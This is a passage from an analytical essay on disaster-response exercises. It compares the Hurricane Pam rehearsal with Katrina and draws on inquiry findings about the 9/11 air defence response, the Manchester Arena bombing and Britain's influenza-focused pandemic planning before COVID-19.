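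The state's first proposal covered 14 topics. FEMA found it too expensive, and state officials cut six topics, including evacuation before landfall. Witnesses told the Senate committee that other studies and plans already dealt with evacuation, whereas planners had paid little attention to what would happen after the storm. This was a reasonable way to spend a small budget, but it meant that the exercise took the evacuation rate as given. IEM told participants that 36 per cent of the region's 1.9 million residents and tourists had left, and asked them to plan for the consequences. Nobody had the job of working out how to get more people to leave. The House Select Committee's *A Failure of Initiative* later asked whether a plan that left 300,000 people in a flooded city, with 60,000 deaths, was acceptable.

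More than 300 people from 15 federal agencies, 20 state agencies, 13 parishes and five voluntary organisations met in Baton Rouge from 16 to 23 July 2004. Susan Collins, who chaired the Senate committee, later pointed out that the governor of Louisiana, the mayor of New Orleans and the director of FEMA had not taken part, according to Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006). The Sun Journal (2005) reported that the FEMA director, Michael Brown, said he had followed the planning from the beginning but was almost sure the report had not gone to the White House.

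Researchers at Louisiana State University helped design the storm, a slow hurricane of Category 3 on a five-category scale, with winds of 120 miles an hour and 20 inches of rain. A slow hurricane pushes more seawater ahead of it, and this one left 10 to 20 feet of water in New Orleans. Beriwal put the projected deaths at 61,290, while the Senate committee gives 67,000. Participants also had to assume that 175,000 people were injured and 97 per cent of communications were down.

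The participants worked in groups organised by topic, such as search and rescue, shelter and debris. During the week they realised that they needed eight more groups, including one for hazardous materials, one for draining the city and one for moving rescued people from the water's edge to shelters. The organisers had spent weeks choosing topics and had still left these out, which is good evidence that the scenario's detail helped the participants notice what was missing.

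Two weeks later, IEM produced a 120-page draft that was very uneven. A later version had colour-coded diagrams of supply distribution sites, showing where to put the traffic cones, but did not name the hospitals or airports that responders would use. The chapter on moving rescued people to shelters had a table of how many would need transport on each of seven days, but only "TBD" (to be determined) under tasks, lead agencies and communications. The group had run out of time before it found anyone to provide the buses.

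### The follow-up that officials did not finish

The planners expected to fill these gaps at later workshops. They had to postpone the first, in September 2004, because FEMA could not find $15,000 for participants' travel. That same month, FEMA issued a task order, *Southeast Louisiana Catastrophic Hurricane Plan* (2004), worth almost $200,000, for the contractor to complete the overall plan and its annexes. The Senate committee thought Louisiana should have considered paying for the missing sessions itself.

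About 100 officials met in late November 2004 to continue work on housing, shelter and medical care, and IEM sent out a fuller draft in January. The next workshop, on transport, did not take place until July 2005. Participants judged that they were "less than 10% done" with planning for buses and the people they would carry. A medical workshop ended on 24 August. IEM delivered a draft transport plan on 27 August, and Katrina struck two days later.

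The planners also postponed several topics that they never reached, including, according to Beriwal, command and control, communications, security and feeding. Command and communications are general functions, and few advocates of either all-hazards or scenario-specific exercises would recommend leaving them out. Scott Wells, a senior FEMA official in Louisiana during Katrina, told House investigators that the state had agreed after Pam to learn and practise a unified command structure but had not done so, and that this caused major problems in the storm. He also listed six areas in which the state was supposed to develop more detailed plans, and thought it had made progress only on medical evacuation.

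Officials disagreed about what the draft was. Some state and parish officials considered it a contract. Walter Maestri, the emergency director of Jefferson Parish, next to New Orleans, expected FEMA's trucks two or three days after a storm, but he said substantial help took 11 days to arrive. Beriwal described the draft as a guide that state and local officials should turn into their own detailed plans. Each level of government could therefore believe that another had agreed to do the work.

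### How closely Katrina matched the scenario

*Tropical Cyclone Report Hurricane Katrina* (Knabb, Rhome and Brown, 2023) reports that Katrina reached Louisiana on 29 August 2005 at the upper end of Category 3, with winds of about 127 miles an hour. New Orleans probably had Category 2 winds at most, according to the White House review of the disaster. In January 2006, Beriwal compared the rest of the scenario with the real storm for the Senate, using the figures then available.

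| | Hurricane Pam, as projected | Hurricane Katrina |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the storm | Slow | Faster |
| Rain | 20 inches | 18 inches |
| Flooding in New Orleans | 10 to 20 feet | Up to 20 feet in some areas |
| Levees | Water came over the top | Levees broke |
| Left before landfall | 36% | 80 to 90% |
| In public shelters before landfall | 55,000 | About 60,000 |
| Displaced | 1.1 million people in Louisiana | 1 million people on the Gulf Coast |
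| Lost electricity in Louisiana | 786,359 | 881,400 |
| Buildings | 233,986 collapsed | 250,000 homes destroyed |
| Debris | 12.5 million tons | 22 million tons in Louisiana |
| Hospitals | 15% affected across 13 parishes | All affected in New Orleans |
| Schoolchildren displaced | 252,327 | More than 247,000 |
| Deaths | 61,290 | About 1,100 in Louisiana, with over 3,000 people missing |

Beriwal had a reason to stress the similarities, because her firm had built the scenario. Some rows also compare slightly different things, such as collapsed buildings and destroyed homes. Still, many of the figures for physical damage are close, and the scenario was about as accurate as planners could hope for. Two days before landfall, FEMA's staff warned in briefing slides that Katrina would be worse than Pam.

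In the 2004 draft, participants assumed that no levees would break, an important difference from Katrina. They called this the worst case because the water would have no way out. They planned to open gates and cut through selected levees, which would drain about three-quarters of the city within roughly a week of starting work. During Katrina the levees broke and let water into the city, so engineers had to find and close the gaps. The participants had listed materials for closing uncontrolled breaches, but nobody had stockpiled the steel sheets or arranged standby contracts. The House Select Committee found that the local levee boards had no warning system, and that patchy reports and poor access delayed repairs.

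The projected deaths were also far too high, and the evacuation explains only part of the difference. In the scenario, 64 per cent of the population stayed in the region, compared with 10 to 20 per cent during Katrina. If the people who stayed had died at the projected rate, Katrina would have killed roughly 10,000 to 19,000 people in Louisiana. Either IEM overestimated the danger to those who stayed, or rescuers saved many of them, or both. Forecasters have since lowered the death toll for all states from more than 1,800 to 1,392, according to WGNO's *Hurricane Katrina death toll lower, damage estimate higher, new federal report says*. The revised total includes 341 deaths in Louisiana that the storm caused directly.

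### Which parts of the plan officials used

In the days before landfall, FEMA staff copied the drafts and passed them around headquarters. FEMA also placed IEM planners in the state and federal operations centres. On the night of 28 August, the manager on duty in Washington read the plan and found federal tasks that nobody had started.

Rescuers used the "lily pad" idea from the Pam workshops. Boat and helicopter crews left people on the nearest high ground and went straight back for others, while a separate group was supposed to take those people to medical staging areas. The draft had named three university campuses as staging areas, and officials opened two. According to Beriwal, nearly 100,000 people passed through two staging areas, including more than 15,000 on one busy day. Workshop participants had expected all three campuses together to handle about 5,300 medical checks a day.

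But often no buses came to collect the people on the high ground. The Senate committee found that rescuers had left many of them there for days without food or water. The participants had foreseen this in July 2004. They wrote in the draft that there would not be enough transport for the first 48 to 72 hours, and that bringing water to rescued people would be critical to keeping them alive. A year later they produced a timeline that called for buses and drivers to be in place 50 hours before landfall, but no level of government arranged them. The workshops also failed to find a way to evacuate patients from flooded hospitals, although participants had expected hospital generators to fail.

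Louisiana had a draft plan for a specific scenario that was mostly right, although the House Select Committee blamed "one-size-fits-all plans" that took no account of clear warnings. In New Orleans, poor follow-up to the exercise was a greater problem than the accuracy of the scenario. Some follow-up would have been useful even if the scenario had been wrong. Drivers hired because of Pam could also have evacuated the city after an accident at a chemical plant, whereas generators moved upstairs would have helped only in a flood.

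### How much the exercise helped

Eric Tolbert, FEMA's former director of response, told the Senate committee that the response would have been even worse without the exercise, and Beriwal argued that Pam had saved lives. The strongest example in the exercise's defense is the evacuation by road. More than 1.2 million people left in the 48 hours before landfall, helped by a contraflow plan that opened inbound lanes to traffic leaving the city. State transport officials had revised this plan after Pam and earlier hurricanes. They adjusted traffic lights, stopped roadworks and coordinated more closely with private companies. They told the House Select Committee that Pam had greatly improved the plan.

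It is hard to know how much of this success to credit to the exercise, which had left out evacuation before landfall. Officials had also learned from the earlier hurricanes. Beriwal attributed much of the high evacuation rate to accurate forecasts and news coverage. She also thought the projected deaths had influenced officials, and New Orleans did order its first mandatory evacuation. Such a frightening estimate may well have made that decision easier, but officials could have learned the number from a briefing.

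The medical staging areas are stronger evidence, because participants developed the idea and chose the campuses a year before anyone needed them. Officials could use this part of the draft without much further preparation, whereas the transport plan depended on contracts and drivers that nobody had secured.

Contraflow also helped only people who could get a ride. FEMA had known since May 2002 that about 100,000 people in the New Orleans area had no transport of their own. The August 2001 proposal had asked the contractor to identify pick-up points and vehicles to evacuate them before a storm, but officials cut pre-landfall evacuation and other topics from the exercise in 2004 to save money.

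## Recognising an event that does not fit the rehearsal

Louisiana's officials knew from the forecasts that a hurricane was coming. In many other emergencies, responders start with a few confusing signs and have to decide what kind of event they face before they can choose a plan.

An exercise teaches people how an event begins as well as what to do about it. They learn which signs come first and who is likely to report them. If a real event begins the same way, they need only two or three signs to recognise it, and can start work while less experienced colleagues are still asking questions. If it begins differently, they may take it for something more familiar. The mistake can last a long time, because they look for evidence where they expect to find it and call the organisations that would deal with the event they have in mind.

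Daily work also shapes what responders expect, often more strongly than a single exercise attended two years earlier. When responders misread an event, it can therefore be hard to tell how much their training contributed.

### Four hijacked planes

The attacks of 11 September 2001 allow an unusual comparison because air traffic controllers in several cities saw similar signs of trouble within about 75 minutes but knew different things about what was happening elsewhere. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks for the US government, reconstructed the morning from radar data, recordings and interviews.

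Controllers followed planes mainly by transponder, a device that broadcasts a plane's identity and altitude. They sometimes lost radio contact with a pilot briefly and thought little of it. Losing both the radio and the transponder was rare, and normally meant a catastrophic failure or a crash. Their instructions for a hijacking assumed that the pilot would report it, by radio or by setting the transponder to code 7500. The hijackers switched off the transponders on three of the four planes.

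| Flight | First signs | What controllers thought | When the military heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | No reply from 8:14; transponder off at 8:21 | Radio failure, until they heard a threatening voice at about 8:25 | 8:37, nine minutes before it hit the World Trade Center |
| United 175 | Transponder code changed at 8:47; controller noticed at 8:51 | Possible hijacking by 8:53 | 9:03, at about the moment it hit the World Trade Center |
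| American 77 | Turned off course at 8:54; vanished from radar at 8:56 | Mechanical or electrical failure and a crash, with doubts by 9:20 | 9:34, as a missing plane, less than four minutes before it hit the Pentagon |
| United 93 | Sounds of screaming on the radio at 9:28 | Hijacking, perhaps with a bomb, by 9:34 | 10:07, four minutes after it crashed in Pennsylvania |

The controller responsible for United 175 already knew about American 11. Two minutes after he noticed the changed transponder code, he told a colleague that "we may have a hijack". The controller in Indianapolis who was following American 77 had heard nothing about New York. When the plane vanished from his screen, he concluded that it had broken down and crashed. His centre asked an Air Force search and rescue unit to look for a downed aircraft, and asked the West Virginia police whether anyone had reported a crash. He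 and two managers searched to the west and southwest, along the planned route, while the plane flew east towards Washington. It travelled undetected for 36 minutes. The centre began to doubt that it had crashed only after learning of the other hijackings.

This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of expectations. For more than eight minutes, poor radar coverage and the way the software processed radar data kept American 77 off the Indianapolis screens, so a controller who suspected a hijacking would also have lost it at first. But it reappeared at 9:05 and stayed in the centre's airspace for another six minutes. By then the controllers either had stopped looking or were looking in the wrong direction.

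Boston's controllers recognised the hijacking of American 11 partly by luck. According to the 9/11 Commission, the hijacker flying the plane apparently did not know how to work the radio and broadcast to the controllers a message meant for the passengers. Terry Biggio of the Boston control centre told investigators that the silent radio, the missing transponder signal and the change of course had worried him enough to alert his regional office, but he doubted that his staff would have called it a hijacking without the threatening voice.

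A radio fault was still a sensible first guess, because nobody had hijacked a plane inside the United States since 1991 and controllers lost contact with pilots far more often than planes were hijacked. Controllers misread the event at least as much because of their experience as because of their instructions.

After the second crash, managers in Boston changed their understanding of the threat, but soon applied the new one too widely. Both planes that hit the World Trade Center were Boeing 767s that had left Boston on transcontinental flights. Delta 1989 fitted the same description, so at 9:41 the managers reported it as a possible hijacking. Air defence staff sent fighters from Ohio and Michigan to intercept it. Its transponder had stayed on throughout, and it landed safely in Cleveland. Meanwhile, United 93 was flying towards Washington, and the air defence staff did not know about it.

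### What air defence had rehearsed

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint command of the United States and Canada, was responsible for the military response. It had considered that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons and had held exercises on this threat. Its planners assumed that the aircraft would come from overseas, perhaps carrying a weapon of mass destruction, which gave participants time to identify the target and send up fighters.

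*Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, describes a proposal for an exercise scenario in which a hijacked airliner would crash into the Pentagon. Planners dropped the idea early on because they considered it too unrealistic and a distraction from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea. The scenario closely resembled the actual attack, but the airliner was supposed to come from overseas, so the exercise would have taught participants to expect more time than they had.

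Other exercises included hijackings, but mostly as minor events. A former Commission staff member recalls on a blog (oredigger61, *9-11*) that participants generally dealt with the hijackings only on paper.

Under the protocol for a real hijacking, a controller would tell a supervisor, and the news would travel up to a hijack coordinator at the headquarters of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control. The coordinator would ask the Pentagon's command centre for fighters, and the centre would seek approval from the office of the Secretary of Defense. Orders would then go down NORAD's chain of command to the pilots, who would follow five miles behind the hijacked plane and watch it.

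According to the 9/11 Commission, this protocol assumed that the plane would be easy to identify and would not try to disappear, that officials would have time to work through the chain of command, and that the hijackers would not use the plane as a missile. The Commission judged the protocol "unsuited in every respect for what was about to happen". It would have suited the last hijacking that controllers and the military had handled together, in 1993, when a Lufthansa plane flew to New York and the incident ended after 11 hours without injuries.

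On 11 September, controllers took about eleven minutes to recognise that something worse than a radio fault had happened to American 11. The news took another thirteen minutes to reach NORAD, even though managers in Boston skipped most of the reporting chain. Slow reporting therefore caused at least as much delay as misrecognition.

### The exercise under way that morning

On 11 September 2001, NORAD was in the middle of Vigilant Guardian, an exercise that simulated an attack on North America by bombers from the former Soviet Union. When Boston's air traffic control centre called at 8:37 to ask for fighters, the person who answered at NORAD's northeastern sector asked whether this was real or an exercise. Aviation Week (2002) reported that the sector's commander, Colonel Robert Marr, wondered the same thing.

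General Ralph Eberhart, the head of NORAD, testified that it took about 30 seconds to adjust from the exercise to the real event. He had a reason to play down any confusion, but the recording supports him, because Boston answered immediately that the call was not a test. The 9/11 Commission concluded that the exercise, if anything, sped up the response, because it had brought extra staff on duty. The fighters took off from Cape Cod at 8:53, about six minutes after American 11 crashed, so saving those 30 seconds would not have got them to New York in time.

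An exercise about Soviet bombers helped somewhat against hijackers because its timing put people at their desks. Any scenario would have put the same people there, so this is little evidence of whether earlier practice against bombers had prepared them.

### What people managed to improvise

The 9/11 Commission described the air defence that morning as improvised, and some of the improvisation was impressive. Boston's managers telephoned the northeastern sector directly. Marr's superior, Major General Larry Arnold, recalled telling him to launch the fighters and "we'll get authorities later". At about 9:42 Ben Sliney, the national operations manager at the FAA's command centre in Virginia, ordered every plane in the country to land at the nearest airport. About 4,500 aircraft landed without incident.

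Nobody had ever given such an order before, but the controllers knew how to carry out each part of it because they guided planes to airports every day. They did not need to know who was attacking or what the next target might be. Their general skill transferred almost perfectly to a task that each controller could do with familiar colleagues and equipment.

The FAA and the military did much worse at tasks they had to do together. Controllers in Cleveland quickly recognised the danger to United 93, and FAA headquarters knew about the hijacking by 9:34. At 9:36, Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested fighters and offered to call a nearby base. The command centre replied that more senior people had to decide. At 9:49 it raised the question with headquarters again, and an official there answered that everybody had just left the room. Nobody at headquarters ever asked the military for help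 with the flight. The passengers, who had learned of the earlier attacks by telephone, fought the hijackers, and the plane crashed at 10:03.

On 11 September 2001, the FAA, the White House and the Pentagon each set up their own conference call. Nobody from the FAA was on the Pentagon's air threat call for its first 48 minutes, and the representative who then joined had no responsibility for hijackings and no access to the people making decisions. This was a failure to meet response-generated demands, which arise from the response itself, and a better picture of the hijackers' intentions would not have solved it.

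An exercise had already exposed one of these gaps. In 1998 Richard Clarke, a White House counterterrorism official, chaired a discussion of a scenario in which terrorists loaded a small jet with explosives in Atlanta and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send fighters, but would need the president to tell them when they could shoot, and had no mechanism for asking him. The 9/11 Commission found that the exercise ended without a clear solution. On the morning of 11 September 2001, some time between 10:10 and 10:15, Vice President Dick Cheney authorised fighters to engage an approaching plane, United 93, which had already crashed. Clarke's scenario was closer to the real attack than NORAD's exercises were, since its plane took off inside the United States, but officials gained little from it because they did not fix the problem it revealed.

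General-purpose procedures can also mislead people. More than half an hour after American 11 crashed, a mistaken report placed it on its way to Washington, and fighters from Langley Air Force Base in Virginia took off at 9:30 to intercept it. Their order did not include the target's location or distance. They also had a generic flight plan, 60 miles due east, meant to get them out of the local airspace quickly. The lead pilot and the local controller thought this plan replaced the original order, so the fighters headed out over the ocean. They were about 150 miles away when American 77 hit the Pentagon. The plan would probably have done less harm if the threat had been bombers approaching from the sea.

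### New York's command centre

New York City lost its emergency operations centre that day, when fire gutted 7 World Trade Center. Officials set up a temporary centre in a police training facility and later moved to a pier on the Hudson River that the city had been preparing for a bioterrorism exercise.

In *Planning and Improvisation in Emergency Management*, McEntire, Boudrot and colleagues treat the move as a successful improvisation that clearly made the city more resilient, and cite a study of it by the disaster researchers James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf. McEntire and colleagues use "improvisation" to mean adapting to an emergency's particular circumstances as it unfolds, even if this requires departing from the plan.

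The officials could continue because their work did not depend on one building. They knew which organisations had to be present and what each needed to know, and they could use that knowledge almost anywhere. Advocates of all-hazards preparedness want exercises to build this kind of capacity.

But New York also had a large police department with a suitable building, and a pier that it could turn over to emergency managers. A town of 20,000 people might have equally capable staff and nowhere to put them. The timing of the exercise was luck, and its subject hardly mattered. A plan for treating victims of a biological attack would not help anyone search a collapsed skyscraper, but the space was useful for both.

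One case cannot show how much each of these contributed. To find out, researchers would have to compare New York with cities that had similar staff but fewer buildings to spare, or the reverse. Planners can still depend less on luck by choosing a second site in advance and running an exercise from it, using any scenario.

McEntire and colleagues give other examples of improvisation. BP had planned to clean up an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico with skimmers, which collect oil from the surface. When its Deepwater Horizon well failed far below the surface in 2010, engineers had to find a way to cap it. When the space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas and Louisiana in 2003, emergency managers there had no plan for such an event and had to adapt other plans to deal with the debris and human remains. Both responses required technical expertise as well as coordination.

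It is less clear whether exercises make people better at improvising. According to the chapter, education and training may help, but most studies of planning rely on interviews with individual managers or on anecdotes. The chapter's examples are also mostly successes, and responders who improvised badly may have had similar training. Experiments with unpredictable training are a better test.

### The Manchester Arena bombing

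On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people in the City Room, a foyer of the Manchester Arena in northern England, as they were leaving a concert or collecting children from it. The Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022), chaired by Sir John Saunders, devoted the second volume of its report to the emergency response.

The services had rehearsed a different kind of attack a year earlier. Exercise Winchester Accord, held at the Trafford Centre shopping mall in May 2016, simulated suicide bombers and gunmen moving through the site looking for victims. The exercise followed the attacks in Paris the previous November, according to The Independent.

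Operation Plato was the British police's national plan for such an attack. The Independent's *Manchester Arena bombing inquiry* explains that, under the plan, police designate a hot zone that only suitably trained firearms officers may enter, which affects when other services can reach the casualties. This is sensible while gunmen are at large, because unarmed paramedics could be shot, but after a single explosion with no further attackers it can leave people bleeding without help.

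Inspector Dale Sexton, the duty officer in charge of the police response, declared Operation Plato. After the Paris attacks, he had good reason to fear that gunmen might follow the bomber. But firearms officers soon established that there were no armed terrorists in the City Room, and they guarded its entrances. Andrea Bradbury, who had retired from counter-terrorism policing two months before and was injured in the blast, knew at once that it was a bomb and never thought a gunman was involved. She telephoned the on-call counter-terrorism officer in neighbouring Lancashire three times, and later went to police headquarters in Manchester to tell them in person.

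Sexton neither told the other emergency services that he had declared Operation Plato nor kept the declaration under review, as Police Professional's *Inquiry criticises failures of emergency services on night of Manchester bombing* reports. He said he kept quiet on purpose because he feared the other services would not send key responders into the City Room. Saunders concluded instead that Sexton "simply had too much to do", according to Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’*.

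These explanations point to different problems. On Sexton's account, he saw that the plan did not fit and tried to protect the casualties from its effects. The plan would have been so rigid that an experienced officer thought it safer to hide it from the people meant to follow it. On Saunders's account, Sexton needed fewer tasks or more help, and the same failure could have happened under a different plan. Whichever is right, his silence meant the services could not discuss together whether the scene was safe.

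Only one paramedic was in the City Room during the first 44 minutes, and only three ever went in to treat people there. They took no stretchers, and police officers, arena staff and members of the public carried the injured out on advertising boards, crowd barriers and tables. Firefighters had suitable stretchers but did not arrive until two hours after the explosion, according to IQ Magazine's *Manchester attack report slams emergency response*. Saunders found that one victim, John Atkinson, would probably have survived if the response had been better, and that there was a remote possibility of saving another, Saffie-Rose Roussos.

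### Why hospital staff may have gained more

Some rehearsed parts of the response worked. Firearms officers reached the arena quickly and in large numbers. The ambulance service had a draft plan for distributing patients between hospitals, and the Manchester Arena Inquiry found that it worked well. Casualties went to hospitals that were equipped for their injuries and had staff waiting, though Saunders was concerned about how long the casualties took to arrive.

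Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of emergency exercises for health staff in *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS) for healthcare providers*. In an Emergo exercise, participants move paper figures of patients around whiteboards representing the scene and the hospital. Each figure lists a patient's injuries, and participants have to find staff and treatment for that patient in real time. The review reports that a recent Emergo exercise had made a significant difference to how health staff responded to a real mass-casualty incident. This finding comes from a single study, and the review did not assess the quality of the studies it covered.

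This training may transfer well because, by the time patients reach the operating theatre, their injuries determine most of what the staff must do. A surgeon does not have to decide whether gunmen are loose in a railway station, and a patient with a torn artery needs much the same care whether the police suspect one attacker or five. In one Emergo exercise modelled on a real emergency, participants made almost the same surgical decisions as the staff in the real one.

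The Emergo studies in the review reported no results on teamwork or on command and coordination, the areas in which Manchester's emergency services did worst. Health staff may therefore be right that exercises helped them, even though the services had not learned to work together.

### Separating the script from poor communication

The rehearsal of a marauding attack may not have been the main cause of the failures in Manchester. Sexton had not told the ambulance and fire services that he had declared Operation Plato, so the declaration alone cannot explain why their crews stayed away. Some commanders may have feared gunmen without knowing of the declaration. The Manchester Arena Inquiry found that commanders were willing to take risks themselves, but some were reluctant to send others into danger. They also lacked information that would have helped them assess the danger.

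The police had that information. Nobody asked for the opinion of their commander at the scene, who thought the City Room was safe enough for rescuers without protective equipment. The firearms officers there and the only paramedic inside thought so too.

Britain's emergency services already had rules for sharing such judgements, the Joint Emergency Services Interoperability Principles (JESIP). In any major incident, these require commanders from each service to meet in one place, or at least communicate, and to assess the risk together. Services are supposed to train everyone in them. In Manchester the commanders did not meet, the control rooms had no shared radio channel, and most of the other responders did not notice that the fire service was missing.

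Manchester is therefore poor evidence for replacing specific exercises with generic ones. The services had adopted generic principles for coordination, and these failed too, as they had in earlier incidents. Saunders suggested during the hearings that the services abandon JESIP, but witnesses from all sides convinced him that it was still the best approach. He recommended more practice of "the right sort", including joint exercises for ordinary ambulance crews and the regional fire control room. Many of the people who responded that night had known little or nothing about the plans.

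Earlier exercises had revealed some of the same problems. In Winchester Accord, the duty officer was overwhelmed, particularly early on. Inspectors warned Greater Manchester Police in November 2016, six months before the bombing, that this could happen again in a marauding attack. According to Police Professional's *Chief constable apologises ‘unreservedly’ for ‘inadequate’ response to Manchester Arena bombing*, the inquiry found that the force was well aware of the risk by 2017 but had not done enough about it. The force later admitted that it had not acted on what it learned from exercises.

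Winchester Accord worked as a test. Its scenario differed from the bombing in an important way, but the exercise correctly showed that the duty officer was overworked. His workload came partly from the scenario, since an armed attack gave him extra decisions about firearms officers and zones. But a force could have relieved him of other tasks without knowing whether the next attacker would carry a rifle or a bomb.

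The harm from the script itself is harder to measure. It probably made gunmen seem more likely, and it gave the police a plan that could keep rescuers out of the room where people needed them. If Sexton had reviewed the declaration after firearms officers searched the City Room, he could have corrected the mistake early. An exercise could train duty officers to do this by having the first reports suggest gunmen and later ones contradict them. But an officer too busy to answer the telephone would still miss the later reports, so the force would also have to reduce the duty officer's workload.

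The Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service addressed both problems in March 2020 by placing its duty liaison officer beside the police duty officer at police headquarters. The change, which resulted partly from joint exercises, lets the two officers compare what their crews are seeing without having to reach each other by phone.

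## Britain's influenza plans and the COVID-19 pandemic

Greater Manchester Police had learned from an exercise that their duty officer would be overloaded, but they had not fixed the problem by the time the bomber struck. British governments made a similar mistake with pandemics, on a larger scale and over many more years. They held 13 major exercises relevant to pandemics between 2003 and 2018, and in 2019 many people in Britain and abroad thought the country was among the world's best prepared. The UK had officially recorded more than 225,000 deaths involving COVID-19 by June 2023.

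In *Module 1*, the first report of the public inquiry she chairs, Hallett (2024) concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" by concentrating on influenza. This is a weaker argument against preparing in detail for one threat than it looks, because several of the exercises were about coronaviruses, and participants had asked for many of the measures that the country later lacked.

### How planners chose their worst case

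From 2005 the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the emergency planning unit in the Cabinet Office, produced a classified assessment of the risks facing the country. Its staff grouped similar risks instead of listing every possible event, and described each group with one reasonable worst-case scenario, a challenging but plausible version of the risk. National and local planners used these scenarios to work out what they would need. The secretariat meant the scenarios as illustrations, but in 2010 Dame Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic, warned that people might read them as predictions.

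A scenario had to be likely enough to include, and it had to be informative and represent the consequences of similar risks. In 2014 and 2016, the secretariat excluded scenarios with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in the next five years. In 2019, it excluded those with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance over the next one to two years. Both thresholds are very roughly 1 in 100,000 a year.

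A coronavirus pandemic would almost certainly have passed the first test. Two dangerous new coronaviruses had appeared within ten years, SARS in 2002 and MERS in 2012, and the threshold was very low. Officials left it out because they thought the influenza scenario already represented every pandemic. They did keep a separate scenario for other emerging infections, but they modelled it on SARS, which had killed 774 people worldwide and nobody in Britain. Hallett compares the two scenarios in three successive assessments:

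| Year | Pandemic influenza | Other emerging infection |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 deaths; half the population ill | 200 deaths; 2,000 ill |
| 2016 | 750,000 deaths; 30 million ill | 101 to 1,000 deaths; 2,000 to 10,000 ill |
| 2019 | 820,000 deaths; 32.8 million ill | 200 deaths; 2,000 ill |

Planners calculated the figure for influenza deaths by assuming that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5 per cent of those people would die. They left out any government response because they thought its effect was too hard to predict. For the other infection, the 2019 assessment assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control.

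The two death tolls for 2019 differ by a factor of 4,100, but the larger describes an epidemic that nobody tries to stop, and the smaller describes one that health officials stop early. Anyone who compared only the totals would have concluded that influenza was the only infection that could overwhelm the country. The expert committee behind the second scenario had been more careful in 2013, when it called an outbreak of this kind likely but said that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact any further.

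### What this meant for testing, tracing and stockpiles

Neither scenario gave officials a reason to build a mass testing system. Public Health England, the agency responsible for infectious disease, expected to test a few hundred people in an outbreak like SARS, which its staff called "large scale". In an influenza pandemic, it expected half the country to fall ill and planned to test only for surveillance and research. Its chief executive, Duncan Selbie, told the inquiry that before 2020 nobody had prepared laboratories to expand quickly. Local health teams had a contact tracing system after the Ebola epidemic of 2013 to 2016, but it could handle only small numbers.

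Specialist hospital capacity was also small. NHS England set up four centres for dangerous airborne infections, with two beds each. These eight beds might have been enough for the first few cases of MERS.

Stockpiling protective equipment was the part of the influenza plan that transferred best to COVID-19, since staff need masks and gloves for either disease, but officials needed better distribution. Sir Christopher Wormald, the senior civil servant at the health department, said that the country never ran out of equipment, although staff in some places had too little or the wrong kind. Matt Hancock, the health secretary from July 2018, said that officials had trouble getting supplies out of the stockpile quickly.

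The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011. It said that containing a new influenza virus abroad or on arrival in the UK would almost certainly be impossible. It called for services to be able to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 additional deaths in as little as 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks. The government would encourage healthy people to carry on with normal life and rely on voluntary compliance with its advice. The strategy included handwashing and advice to stay at home, and kept legal restrictions as a last resort, but nobody had worked out when to use them or what they would cost. George Osborne, the chancellor from 2010 to 2016, said that the Treasury had never made plans for asking the whole population to stay at home for months.

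Officials also thought they had a plan for SARS. The national risk assessments repeatedly mentioned one between 2008 and 2019, but the government could not produce it when the inquiry asked, and Hallett was not satisfied that it had ever existed. She received only two interim plans, from 2003 and 2014, which health agencies had written mainly for their own use.

### The five flaws

Hallett found five flaws in the way the government assessed risks:

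1. Planners relied too much on a single scenario, pandemic influenza, and on how likely it was.
2. They prepared for the effects of the disease and gave little thought to preventing its spread.
3. They treated emergencies separately and neglected how one could set off another, or how the response itself could do harm.
4. They overlooked long-term weaknesses, such as poverty and poor health, that would make some people more vulnerable.
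5. They did not connect the risks to the skills, equipment and infrastructure that the country would need.

Only the first flaw concerns the choice of scenario, and planners using an all-hazards approach could make the other four mistakes just as easily. The third flaw was particularly expensive. Lockdown contributed to a 25 per cent fall in national output between February and April 2020, and nobody had assessed that economic risk beforehand. The government's chief scientific adviser, Sir Patrick Vallance, had written to the secretariat in July 2019 to point out that its method did not deal well with connected risks.

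Correcting the fifth flaw would also change how planners estimate a worst case. Hallett suggests they first identify a risk and build what they need to meet it, then recalculate the risk using the capabilities they have. A country that can test and trace at scale should expect fewer deaths from the same virus. The 2019 assessment's estimate for the smaller outbreak relied on contact tracing that would work only while the outbreak stayed small.

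### What the exercises rehearsed

The five exercises below covered many of the problems that COVID-19 later caused, but no single exercise covered them all.

| Exercise | Disease and scale | Similar to COVID-19 | Different from COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipshape, June 2003 | SARS; rising cases in south-west England and Wales | New coronavirus; contact tracing and isolation | Regional; few people caught SARS without symptoms |
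| Winter Willow, January to February 2007 | Influenza; UK-wide | National scale; respiratory virus | Influenza |
| Ebola surge exercise, March 2015 | Ebola; several patients in four English hospitals | Too few specialist beds | Spreads by contact; few patients |
| Alice, February 2016 | MERS; 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts | Coronavirus; testing and quarantine | Small; far deadlier for each patient |
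| Cygnus, October 2016 | Influenza; up to half the population ill and 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths | National scale; pressure on hospitals and care homes | Began in the seventh week |

The Health Protection Agency held Shipshape, a tabletop exercise, soon after doctors confirmed Britain's first case of SARS. Participants worried about intensive care beds, protective equipment, contact tracing and the lack of spare NHS staff. They also asked for a strategy for care homes, 17 years before COVID-19 reached them. More than 85 per cent of the delegates who commented mentioned the need for good communication, so this specific scenario also exposed a general problem. In Northern Ireland, participants in another SARS exercise, Goliath, wanted more discussion of how to prevent the initial spread.

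Two years later the agency published the lessons of the real SARS epidemic. Countries with large outbreaks had controlled them through contact tracing, quarantine and isolation at home, without a rapid test, a vaccine or an effective treatment. British officials therefore had evidence by 2005 that health services could stop at least one coronavirus.

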